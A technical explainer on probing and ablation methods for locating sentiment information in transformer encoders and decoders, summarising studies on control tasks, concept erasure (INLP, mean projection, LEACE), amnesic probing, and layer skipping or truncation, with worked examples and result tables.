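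The states up to layer 9 may contain sentiment information despite their low scores, because a clustering algorithm splits states along whatever differences are largest. Suppose two topics lie 10 units apart in one direction, and positive and negative tweets lie 2 units apart in another, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The algorithm would split the tweets by topic and match the sentiment labels about half the time, while a linear probe would get 98% right. The study shows that sentiment becomes one of the main differences between the states in the last three layers.

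### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe is a trained model, so its accuracy may reflect what it learned from its own training examples as much as what the encoder computed. If a hidden state encodes only which words are in a text, a flexible enough probe can learn which words are positive and score well.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, which a probe can predict only by memorising the words, and defined

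selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes for part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, a recurrent text model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

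An experimenter could test a sentiment probe by giving each animal in Marion and colleagues' templates a random label. If the probe learned random labels such as "cat means positive" as easily as the real ones, its accuracy on the real labels would be weak evidence of what BERT had computed.

Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to test for other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. But all 50 probes at the main layers beat a control based on each position's success rate.

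Accuracy on a control task depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the states came from a randomly initialised model. Subtracting control accuracy therefore doesn't cleanly isolate what the probe learned by itself.

Intervening on the model avoids the problem, because what a probe has memorised can't change the model's output. It can also distinguish between layers where a probe performs equally well. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a decoder for text and images, had 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, while the intervention had by far its most notable effect at layer 5.

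### Information that survives ablation in duplicate

Ablation can mislead as well, by leaving a second copy of the information in place. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, considers experiments that remove only the direction a probe uses, not the whole hidden state. Suppose a state has two components, and both contain the label y:

h = (y, y)

If the probe uses the first component, removing that component leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can recover y from the second component. If the rest of the model uses the second component, its accuracy doesn't change, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model never needed y. If the rest of the model uses the first component, accuracy collapses even though the second still contains y.

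Jiang found such leftover information in small models trained on formal tasks. In one, a probe scored 98.7% before the removal and a newly trained probe scored 98.8% after it. On two of the tasks, removing one direction reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing up to 100 directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 78% to 98% in nine of ten model-task combinations, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4%. The same objection applies to Sharma and colleagues' result for nesting depth, since depth may have remained readable elsewhere in the state.

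Overwriting the classification token's whole state removes all the sentiment information in that token, but not the copies at other positions. Jiang recommends training a new probe after each ablation, which also works here. After overwriting the token at layer 6, the experimenter trains new probes on it at layers 7 to 12. If their accuracy is back to normal by layer 8, the token regained sentiment information from the other positions within two layers.

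## Removing only the sentiment component of a hidden state

Overwriting the classification token's state after layer 6 erases its sentiment information along with everything else the state holds, such as syntax, topic and position. If accuracy falls, any of these losses may be the cause. For example, layer 7 may need information about which word "but" connects to in order to weigh "thin" against "loved". Direction removal subtracts only the part of the state that carries sentiment and keeps the rest.

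### Subtracting one direction

Let v be a vector of length 1 that points from negative towards positive sentiment. The dot product h · v measures how far the state h extends along v, so the state's sentiment component is (h · v)v. Subtracting it gives

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Since v · v = 1, the new state has h′ · v = h · v − h · v = 0. Every review now has the same value along v, so a classifier that uses only this value would give them all the same label.

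In two dimensions, let v = (0.6, 0.8), and let the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), distinguish film reviews from hotel reviews:

| Review | State h | h · v | State after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, film | (2.0, 1.0) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Negative, film | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Positive, hotel | (0.4, 2.2) | 2 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Subtracting the sentiment component makes the hidden states of the two film reviews identical, but the hidden state of the hotel review still differs from them. If the topic and sentiment directions were not perpendicular, the subtraction would also remove some of the topic information.

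Removing the sentiment component is usually a small change. If a state of length 28 has a sentiment component of 7, removing it leaves a vector of length √(784 − 49), or about 27.1. As with whole states, the experimenter can also set the component to its average, using h′ = h − ((h − μ) · v)v.

### Three ways to choose what to remove

The formula works only if v is the right direction and sentiment lies along no other. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced, deals with further directions by repeating the subtraction. The experimenter trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the direction of its weights w, trains a new classifier on what is left, and continues until a classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label:

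P = I − w wᵀ / ‖w‖²

h′ = Pₖ … P₂ P₁ h

Here I is the identity matrix, and each P removes one direction. One round is not enough because several directions can each carry some information about the property. INLP guarantees that the classifiers it trained no longer work, but it may remove dozens or hundreds of directions, and the later ones can have little to do with the property.

Mean projection takes the difference between the average positive state and the average negative state, d = μ₊ − μ₋, and removes each state's component along d. The two averages then coincide, because they differed only along d. In tests on gender information, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed other relations between words less. However, a few extreme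 states can shift an average and therefore change d.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat one that ignores the hidden state if and only if both classes have the same average state. The paper calls this property linear guardedness. Equal averages are enough because, for any linear predictor and any convex loss (including the usual training loss for classifiers), the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average state. If the classes share an average state, always predicting the output for that state therefore does at least as well as using each text's own state.

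The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), achieves guardedness with the smallest possible mean squared change to the states. With two labels, both methods move a state only along d, but by different amounts:

mean projection: h′ = h − [ d · h / (d · d) ] d

LEACE: h′ = h − [ d · Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / (d · Σ⁻¹d) ] d

where μ is the average state and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the components vary together.

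Suppose sentiment shifts only the first of two components, with d = (2, 0) and μ = (0, 0). The first component has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8 because both also depend on review length. Mean projection turns the state (3, 2) into (0, 2), erasing the first component. LEACE turns it into (1.6, 2), keeping the part of the first component that can be predicted from the second. The mean squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1.36 for LEACE. A newly trained linear probe would do equally well after either method, since both erase the same direction. The model's later layers are not retrained, though, so the two edits may affect them differently.

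Even when sentiment is guarded, a linear classifier can sometimes still predict it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can rank two groups differently even if their averages are equal. Suppose 90% of positive reviews score 1 and the rest score −9, while 90% of negative reviews score −1 and the rest score 9. Both averages are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the reviews correctly. The later layers of a transformer are also non-linear, so they may recover information that no linear predictor can. To make recovery harder, *LEACE* applies its method at every layer in turn, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing.

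### Amnesic probing on BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test which grammatical properties a pre-trained BERT needs when it predicts words. They removed each property from the final word states and compared the damage to BERT's predictions with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. In the main version of the test, the input included the words BERT had to predict, and it predicted them with about 94% accuracy before any removal.

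| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
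| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect the start of a phrase well above the baseline, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage to word prediction was about 0.09 (p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, since a correlation would have to reach almost 0.9 to be significant.

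Ranking the properties by damage gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. Comparing properties is therefore risky, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, and the random control matters more than the raw drop. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and random removal did almost as much damage, so the control accounts for most of the drop.

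They also removed a property after one layer and trained new probes to predict it at each later layer. For the 12 parts of speech, removal after any of the first seven layers lowered later probe accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while removal in the second part of the network lowered it by 17 to 46 points. The information removed from the early layers was therefore largely recoverable, just as a classification token can regather information that an overwrite erased.

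When the target words were masked, the pattern reversed. After part-of-speech information was removed at layer 2, probes at later layers scored only 33% to 42%, close to the 31.8% baseline. One plausible reason is that later layers can recover a visible word's part of speech from its identity, which is hidden when the word is masked.

When a property reappears in later layers, it has more possible sources after direction removal than after an overwrite. The treated states may keep non-linear traces of the property, and Elazar and colleagues did not apply the projection to [CLS] or [SEP], so those states could also have supplied it. In a sentiment experiment, leaving [CLS] untreated would matter even more.

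The layer where removal hurt word prediction most differed from the layer where probes worked best. With visible words, probes predicted the part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removal did the most damage at layer 11, where word prediction fell 41 points more than with the random control. With masked words, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes predicted the part of speech accurately only towards the last layers.

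### Fewer directions, less collateral damage

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, Findings of ACL 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. With more than two classes, mean projection and LEACE removed one direction per class. The results for parts of speech with visible words show how much less these methods disturbed the states. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the original and altered states.

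| Classes | Method | Directions | Word accuracy | After random removal | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 0.37 |
| 45 | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 0.80 |
| 45 | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 0.95 |
| 12 | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 0.80 |
| 12 | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 0.91 |
| 12 | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 0.89 |

All three methods reduced the probes' accuracy to roughly that of always guessing the most common label. But for the 45 classes, INLP did less damage than random removal, so the 2021 finding for this property did not replicate. INLP had to remove 765 directions in the new run, compared with 585 in the original. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors such as the classifiers' starting weights.

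In a further control from the original study, they added the correct labels back to the altered states and trained a new output layer. If the removal had erased only the property, this should restore performance. For grammatical relations, accuracy returned to 87.1% after INLP and to almost 97% after the other two methods. The benchmark should be somewhat higher than the model's original accuracy of 94.1%, because Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels to intact states raised accuracy by three to four points.

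These results make mean projection and LEACE better choices than INLP for a sentiment sweep, although most of them come from a single run on one model. Mean projection is sensitive to extreme values, which is a particular concern in RoBERTa because its hidden states have a few very large components. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2025) found that methods which remove a property more completely also tend to disturb other properties more.

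In the 45-class test, removing 45 random directions left the hidden states with a similarity of 0.96 to the originals, compared with 0.80 for mean projection. This weakens the random controls as a comparison, because some of the extra damage from mean projection may come from its much larger change to the states.

### When removing the answer changes nothing

A sentiment label has only two classes, and removing one or two directions may be too little to affect the output. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, encountered this problem with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They applied INLP to the classification token's final state in five BERT and RoBERTa models. The two sentences in each pair differed in one noun phrase, and two known features of the pair determined the correct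 answer.

Removing either feature, or both together, generally did little or no harm to the models' accuracy. As a sanity check, they then removed the correct answer itself:

| Model | Probe accuracy, before and after | Task accuracy before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large with extra logic training | 78.1%, 40.6% | 79.8% | −1.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, "double fine-tuning" | 82.8%, 57.9% | 80.2% | −16.5 |
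| RoBERTa-large | 73.6%, 58.3% | 57.4% | +0.1 |
| BERT-base with extra logic training | 47.1%, 47.4% | 45.9% | 0 |
| BERT-base | 42.4%, 42.2% | 49.4% | 0 |

We can learn little about the method from the two BERT models, because their probe accuracy barely changed and INLP seems to have removed almost nothing. The first RoBERTa model's result is puzzling because the classification head was still 78% accurate on hidden states from which a linear probe could no longer predict sentiment.

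Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the state holds redundant copies of the answer and that INLP removed too few dimensions. They set aside non-linear information because the final classification layer is linear. But if the whole head were linear, it would be a linear classifier that could still predict the answer, so INLP should have continued. Either INLP's classifiers missed a direction that the head uses, or the head extracts the answer non-linearly. RoBERTa's standard head could do this because it applies tanh between its two matrices.

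The reverse experiment kept only the directions INLP had found for the answer and deleted everything else. Adding these directions back raised accuracy steeply, and did so faster and more consistently than adding random ones. Results with random directions were erratic, and as few as three sometimes matched the accuracy of the full state. One random draw is therefore a poor control, and unchanged accuracy after removal does not show that the model ignores the property.

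Removal gave much clearer results for grammatical number in BERT. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) had the model choose between verb forms in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys [goes/go] to the movies", where the correct form depends on the number of "boy". Removing number from the noun's state with INLP reduced accuracy only up to layer 8, while removing it at the masked verb's position reduced accuracy only after layer 9. The information therefore passed from the noun to the verb in the first eight layers, much as sentiment passes from words to the classification token in a sentiment model. Probes could still detect the noun's number at every layer, including those where removing it no longer affected accuracy.

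The model encoded number along different directions for nouns and verbs. Removing the verb directions from a noun did no harm, nor did removing the noun directions from a masked verb. A sentiment direction fitted to the state at "loved" may likewise miss the sentiment in the classification token, so an experimenter should fit directions separately for each kind of position and each layer.

### A sentiment direction in a decoder

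*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), the published version of their earlier study, provides the most direct evidence on sentiment. Their main model was Pythia-2.8b, a decoder with no classification token or classification head. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each movie-review sentence and compared the model's scores for "positive" and "negative" as the next word.

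The direction was found by applying distributed alignment search to templated reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." This method adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping the component along it between a positive and a negative review changes the model's answer as much as possible. The direction was tested on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

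| Replaced with its average, in every layer | Accuracy | Change in score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 62% | −71% |
| Random directions, all tokens | over 99% | less than 1% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 82% | −18% |
| Whole state, commas only | 81% | −17% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so removing one direction eliminated about three quarters of the accuracy above chance. On 2,000 longer IMDB reviews, again all classified correctly beforehand, the same removal lowered accuracy to 57%. The direction came from simple templates, which makes its effect on natural reviews more convincing.

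When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction at every position, accuracy fell by 38 percentage points. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much. The same removals reduced the score difference by 71% and 18%, so by that measure commas account for only about a quarter of the effect. Commas matter by both measures, but the accuracy result depends on how many reviews happened to lie close to the decision boundary.

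Whole-state ablation removes syntax and position information along with sentiment. In the last two rows of the table, overwriting the entire comma state did barely more damage than removing only its sentiment direction, so losing the other information seems to have mattered little for this task. An experimenter could make the same comparison for RoBERTa's classification token at every layer. Where the two ablations do similar damage, the damage from overwriting is probably due to lost sentiment. If overwriting does much more damage, the model may need other information from the state, or sentiment may remain outside the removed direction.

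Tigges and colleagues compare the commas to BERT's classification token. Both have little or no sentiment of their own but collect it from other words, and later computation reads it from them. In a decoder, a comma can attend only to the text before it, so it can summarise the clause that has just ended. The analogy is inexact because fine-tuning forces the classification token's final state to hold the answer, whereas the commas came to collect sentiment without such training. A review can also contain several commas but has only one classification token.

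Tigges and colleagues used short invented stories about people who love or hate parties. They swapped the information that attention reads from either the full stops or the phrases before them, while holding the attention weights fixed. With no extra text, swapping it at the full stops had 29% as much effect as swapping it at the phrases. Adding 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase raised this to 115%.

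The choice of direction also matters. Tigges and colleagues report that in the smaller Pythia-1.4b, swapping the component along the direction from alignment search at a single layer reversed 53.5% of predictions on the Treebank, while using the difference between class means reversed only 17.4%. A weak effect from mean projection may therefore reflect a poorly chosen direction. Alignment search has the opposite risk: it optimises for an effect on the output, so it may find a direction that works by pushing states outside their normal range.

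### Matching the size of the change

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, corrected for the difference in size between targeted and random edits in a study published in November 2026. They took eight emotions, including joy, gratitude, anger and fear, and found a direction for each in two decoders, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. Together the eight directions span seven dimensions. Let Q be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning this space. The intervention, at one layer and on every token of the text, is

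h′ = h − β QQᵀh

Setting β = 1 removes the emotion component completely. On tweets, this lowered sentiment accuracy by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one. Removing seven random dimensions lowered it by only 0.78 and 0.46 points. But removing the emotion component changed 4.66% and 8.10% of the states' squared length, compared with 0.77% and 0.35% for the random dimensions.

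Khan and colleagues therefore chose a smaller β for each text, so that both edits changed the same share of the squared length. They repeated the comparison with 50 random spaces. The emotion removal still did more damage, but the excess was far smaller:

| Dataset | Model | Extra accuracy loss at equal size | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.5B | 2.39 points | 0.002 |
| Tweets | 3B | 1.10 points | 0.042 |
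| SST-2 | 0.5B | 0.66 points | 0.298 |
| SST-2 | 3B | 0.57 points | 0.110 |

After correction for eight comparisons, the effect on tweets remained significant, though only narrowly for the larger model, and no effect on SST-2 was significant. Each test used 600 texts, so the tests could easily have missed a small effect on SST-2. The emotion space also contained 41% to 59% of the squared length of a sentiment direction fitted to the same datasets, so the damage may come from removing ordinary positive and negative sentiment rather than specific emotions.

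The matched test shows that a small change along the emotion directions does more harm than an equally small random change, but it doesn't measure how much the model depends on the emotion information as a whole. The squared size of the change grows with β², so matching the random edits required a β of roughly 0.4 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one. These edits only shrink the emotion component, and a newly trained linear probe can still fully read its information at any β below 1. The drop from 9.33 to 2.39 points therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the original damage was an artefact.

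A larger random edit would test that more directly. Removing about 42 random dimensions from the smaller model's 896, or 166 from the larger model's 2,048, would change the states about as much as complete emotion removal does. The experimenter could then leave β at 1 and compare the losses from the two edits.

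## Why ablating one layer and ablating several give different answers

Phang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base could often skip any single layer with little or no drop in accuracy. On SST-2, accuracy fell a lot only when they skipped three or four middle layers in a row. A sweep that skips one layer at a time would therefore make most of these layers look unimportant. The effects of skipping layers aren't additive, because layers can replace each other and one layer may depend on another's output.

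### Substitutes and chains

Let D(A) be the drop in margin from skipping layer A, and D(A, B) the drop from skipping layers A and B together. The interaction is the joint drop minus the sum of the single drops:

I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

In these invented cases, the margin is 4.0 before any layer is skipped:

| Relation between layers 8 and 9 | Drop without 8 | Drop without 9 | Drop without both | Interaction |
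|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Substitutes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.5 | +3.0 |
| Chain | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

Two layers are substitutes if either can copy the evidence at "loved" to the classification token. Each looks unimportant when ablated alone, because the other still copies the evidence. In a chain, each layer depends on the other. For example, layer 8 might mark at "thin" that "but" plays the word down, and layer 9 might carry that result to the classification token. Ablating either layer stops the result from arriving, and ablating the other as well does no further harm, so adding the drops from the two separate ablations would count the same loss twice.

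The interaction between layers also depends on the measure. Suppose two independent layers each contribute 2.5 to a margin of 4.0. Skipping one leaves 1.5 and skipping both leaves −1.0, so the drops in margin add up exactly. But the predicted label stays correct after skipping either layer alone and flips after skipping both, so the layers look like substitutes when the measure is accuracy.

Researchers have measured interactions mostly in decoders. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examined feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a later year. With blocks numbered from 0, ablating block 1 lowered the score difference by 0.374, ablating block 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 0.216, a positive interaction, so each block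 partly compensates for the loss of the other. Block 0 had negative interactions with blocks 1, 2 and 3, as expected if those blocks process block 0's output.

Backups can make the gap much larger. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), GPT-2 small completed sentences with the correct name by an average margin of 2.57. Ablating the three main attention heads for this task together lowered the margin by only 0.28. Ablating those three and their eight backups lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 obtained by adding the drops from ablating each of the eleven heads alone. The effects were roughly additive for a random set of heads of the same size, so the excess was specific to heads that do the same job.

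*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) applied the same definition to a decoder with 1.5 billion parameters and again found interactions too large to ignore, though it measured only three pairs of components.

### Overwriting the classification token repeatedly

Because each overwrite of the classification token erases everything it has collected so far, overwriting it at several layers differs from skipping several layers. The experimenter can overwrite the token once after layer k, or after every layer up to k, which is cumulative ablation:

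once: h(0, k) = r(k)

cumulative: h(0, l) = r(l) for every l from 0 to k

After a single overwrite at layer 6, re-gathering can begin in layer 7. If the experimenter overwrites the token again after layers 7, 8 and 9, whatever it regains there disappears, and only layers 10 to 12 can refill it. The words can also read from the token, which the last column tracks:

| Token overwritten after | Layers that can refill it | Layers where words can read evidence from it |
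|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 only | 7 to 12 | 2 to 6, 8 to 11 |
| Layers 6 to 9 | 10 to 12 | 2 to 6, 11 |
| Layer 9 only | 10 to 12 | 2 to 9, 11 |
| Layers 0 to 9 | 10 to 12 | 11 |

(The last column omits layer 12, because the word states it produces can't affect the label.)

Overwriting the classification token only after layer 9 leaves it in the same state as overwriting it after every layer through layer 9, but the word states differ. After the single overwrite, they may still contain evidence copied from the token in earlier layers, and layers 10 to 12 can copy that evidence back to the token. Cumulative ablation prevents those earlier copies from forming.

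If the margin is 3.4 after the single overwrite and 2.4 after the cumulative one, the difference of 1.0 would be evidence that had passed from the token to the words and could pass back. Equal margins would suggest that the words did not rely on the token as an intermediary. However, cumulative ablation also exposes the words to an artificial vector in ten layers instead of one. Running it only through layer 3, where the token probably holds little sentiment, would show roughly how much these vectors lower the margin by themselves.

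The interaction formula is misleading for overwrites. In the earlier additive example, erasing the token after layer 7, 8 or 9 lowers the margin by 1.2, 1.8 or 2.4 points respectively. Erasing it after all three lowers the margin by 2.4, because the last overwrite removes everything the other two would. The single drops sum to 5.4, more than the whole margin of 4.6, so the interaction is −3.0 even though every layer contributes independently. For overwrites, it is better to compare erasing after every layer in the span with erasing after only the last.

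### Two clusters of states in RoBERTa

Phang and colleagues started from the similarity between layers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, ALBERT-large and ELECTRA-base on twelve tasks for up to 10,000 steps each. They then compared the classification token's states at every pair of layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how similarly two layers arrange the same texts:

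CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

X and Y contain the token's states at two different layers, with the average state subtracted from each. Each row of X and the matching row of Y come from the same text. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

In almost every RoBERTa and ALBERT model, the states clustered by similarity into two groups, one from earlier layers and one from later layers. The clusters were often more distinct in RoBERTa. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, and Phang and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder for the states to change sharply from one layer to the next.

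High similarity among the later layers suggests that they add little, but CKA can't establish this. Rotating all the states at one layer leaves the CKA score unchanged, but could make a classification head trained on the original directions fail completely. Phang and colleagues therefore tested it by truncation, passing the token's state from an intermediate layer straight to the head and skipping every layer above.

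Discarding the top four layers of RoBERTa, without retraining, lowered its accuracy on Yelp Polarity only from 96.1% to 95.5%. By layer 8, the classification token therefore holds nearly all the sentiment evidence the model needs for its labels, in a form the head can already use. Discarding the layers is a stricter test than erasing the word states after layer 8, which leaves four more layers to process the token. It doesn't show what happens if the token is erased at layer 8, since layers 9 to 12 might rebuild it from the words. The token holds this evidence so early because of fine-tuning, since new heads on the unchanged pretrained encoder did very poorly at every depth.

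Phang and colleagues then skipped every possible run of consecutive layers in RoBERTa models for a subset of the tasks, again without retraining. Longer runs generally did more damage, but location also mattered. Skipping several of the later layers together did little damage. In the middle, skipping more than two layers in a row seemed to heavily reduce performance on MNLI and RTE, two tasks in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On SST-2, the models could skip up to three or four layers in a row without such heavy damage. If skipping each of those layers alone does no harm, the damage from skipping them together is mostly a positive interaction.

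Skipping a single layer was generally harmless, with the first layer as the main exception. Skipping that layer greatly reduced performance on some tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical and rating how similar two sentences are. One likely reason is that layer 2 then receives raw embeddings, which it never had to process in training. The drop in performance may therefore reflect the unfamiliar input to layer 2 more than the amount of task information layer 1 computes.

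ELECTRA was an exception, as its later layers generally differed from each other up to the last one, with only faint clusters for a few tasks, including SST-2 and Yelp Polarity. Removing almost any number of top layers without retraining made it perform extremely poorly. Even with a retrained head, its scores fell quickly after one or two layers were removed.

ELECTRA learns in pretraining to detect which words in a text have been replaced, whereas RoBERTa learns to predict missing words. Phang and colleagues speculate that this explains the difference, but did not test it. The depth at which a sentiment classifier finishes forming sentiment information therefore varies between encoders.

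### Deleting layers from a newer encoder

*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, November 2026) found a similar pattern in ModernBERT-large, which has 28 layers. Khan and Tiwari deleted layers from Laya, a classifier built on this encoder that chooses between named options, and counted how many of its decisions changed on 1,494 synthetic test items, again with no retraining. Only some of the items concern sentiment, and instead of a classification token, Laya uses the states of special markers placed before the options.

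| Layers deleted | Decisions changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87.3% |
| Top 4 | 0.4% | 87.5% |
| Top 6 | 0.7% | 87.2% |
| Top 8 | 2.4% | 86.9% |
| Top 10 | 5.1% | 85.5% |
| Top 14 | 56.1% | 43.3% |
| Middle 4 | 38.0% | 60.6% |
| First layer | 70.3% | 29.9% |
| First 4 | 72.8% | 28.8% |

Deleting only the first layer changed 70.3% of decisions, while deleting only the second, third or fourth changed 13.3%, 9.2% and 7.5%, respectively. These figures add up to 100.3%, but deleting all four layers together changed 72.8%, an interaction of −27.5 points. This gap could occur even if the layers don't form a chain, because Laya is already wrong on most items without the first layer, so deleting more layers can't change many more decisions.

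The top layers affected Laya's confidence much more than its decisions. Deleting seven of them cut its average confidence from 92% to 35% but changed only about 1% of its decisions. Deleting eight shrank margins to roughly a tenth of their original size. Phang and colleagues' truncation results are accuracies, so a similar loss in RoBERTa could have gone undetected.

Choosing layers one at a time worked worse than removing them from the top. Khan and Tiwari ran a greedy search that repeatedly deleted the layer whose removal changed the output probabilities least on 240 training items. Removing the eight layers it chose changed 10.9% of decisions, compared with 2.4% for the top eight. Each step of the search took earlier deletions into account but did not check which of the remaining layers could be removed together.

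The greedy search also optimised a different quantity, favouring layers whose removal shifted little probability between options. Removing the layers it chose shifted 21% of the probability on average, compared with 61% for the top eight layers, so its set was better by that criterion.

The number of removable layers was different for a similar classifier based on mmBERT-base, a 22-layer encoder. On a larger test set, deleting that classifier's top six layers changed 21.4% of decisions, compared with 3.7% for Laya.

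### When the model is retrained

Other studies remove layers and then train what remains. Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, dropped layers from pretrained 12-layer encoders and fine-tuned each shortened model for three epochs. Their SST-2 accuracies were:

| Top layers dropped | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.43% | 92.20% |
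| 2 | 92.20% | 93.46% |
| 4 | 90.60% | 93.00% |
| 6 | 90.25% | 91.97% |

With 872 test sentences, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so RoBERTa's apparent gains may be noise. Even so, RoBERTa can clearly learn the task about as well with its first six layers as with all twelve. Averaged over five tasks, RoBERTa's performance levelled off near layer 7, while BERT's kept improving until layer 11.

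Dropping the bottom layers did the most damage in every model, and dropping the top ones generally worked best when four or six layers were removed. But when only two were removed, dropping layers 9 and 11 worked better than dropping 11 and 12. Sajjad and colleagues also tried removing layers that barely changed the direction of the classification token's state. This worked poorly for BERT, where it selected layers 3 and 5. A layer can leave the classification token's state nearly unchanged and still make necessary changes to the word states.

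Sun and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDB using features from one layer at a time. Renumbered from 1 to 12, their test errors were:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 11.07 | 9.81 | 9.29 | 8.66 | 7.83 | 6.83 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 6.04 | 5.70 | 5.46 | 5.42 |

After one layer, BERT classifies 89% of reviews correctly. If it uses the classification token, as in Sun and colleagues' standard set-up, that token can have collected little more than a weighted tally of single words. Most IMDB reviews can evidently be classified from that alone. The next five layers reduce the error by 4.2 percentage points, and the last six reduce it by 1.4. The difference between layers 11 and 12 is well within sampling error.

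Training BERT with its head on layer 1 pushes that layer to collect sentiment immediately, so the 89% result doesn't show that an ordinary fine-tuned BERT has classified that share of reviews by the end of layer 1. The ordinary model's head uses layer 12, so the token doesn't need to hold any sentiment at layer 1, and the model may spread the work over all twelve layers. Retraining tests whether a shorter network can learn the task, while ablation without retraining tests whether a particular trained network depends on its layers.

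*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) describes its truncation experiments as a rough estimate of task difficulty. It reports that a retrained BERT needed only three layers to perform comparably to the full model on MNLI, although the caption of its plot gives about layer 6. Removing more than two middle layers from Phang and colleagues' RoBERTa without retraining made it perform much worse on the same task. The two results are compatible, even though the models differ, because a few layers can learn most of MNLI while a model trained with twelve comes to rely on many of them.

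Merchant and colleagues also froze the lower layers at their pretrained weights and fine-tuned the rest. MNLI accuracy fell significantly only when they froze the last two layers too. This shows that fine-tuning for MNLI needs to change only a small part of the network, but the model may still need the frozen layers, because they still run and may supply essential information.

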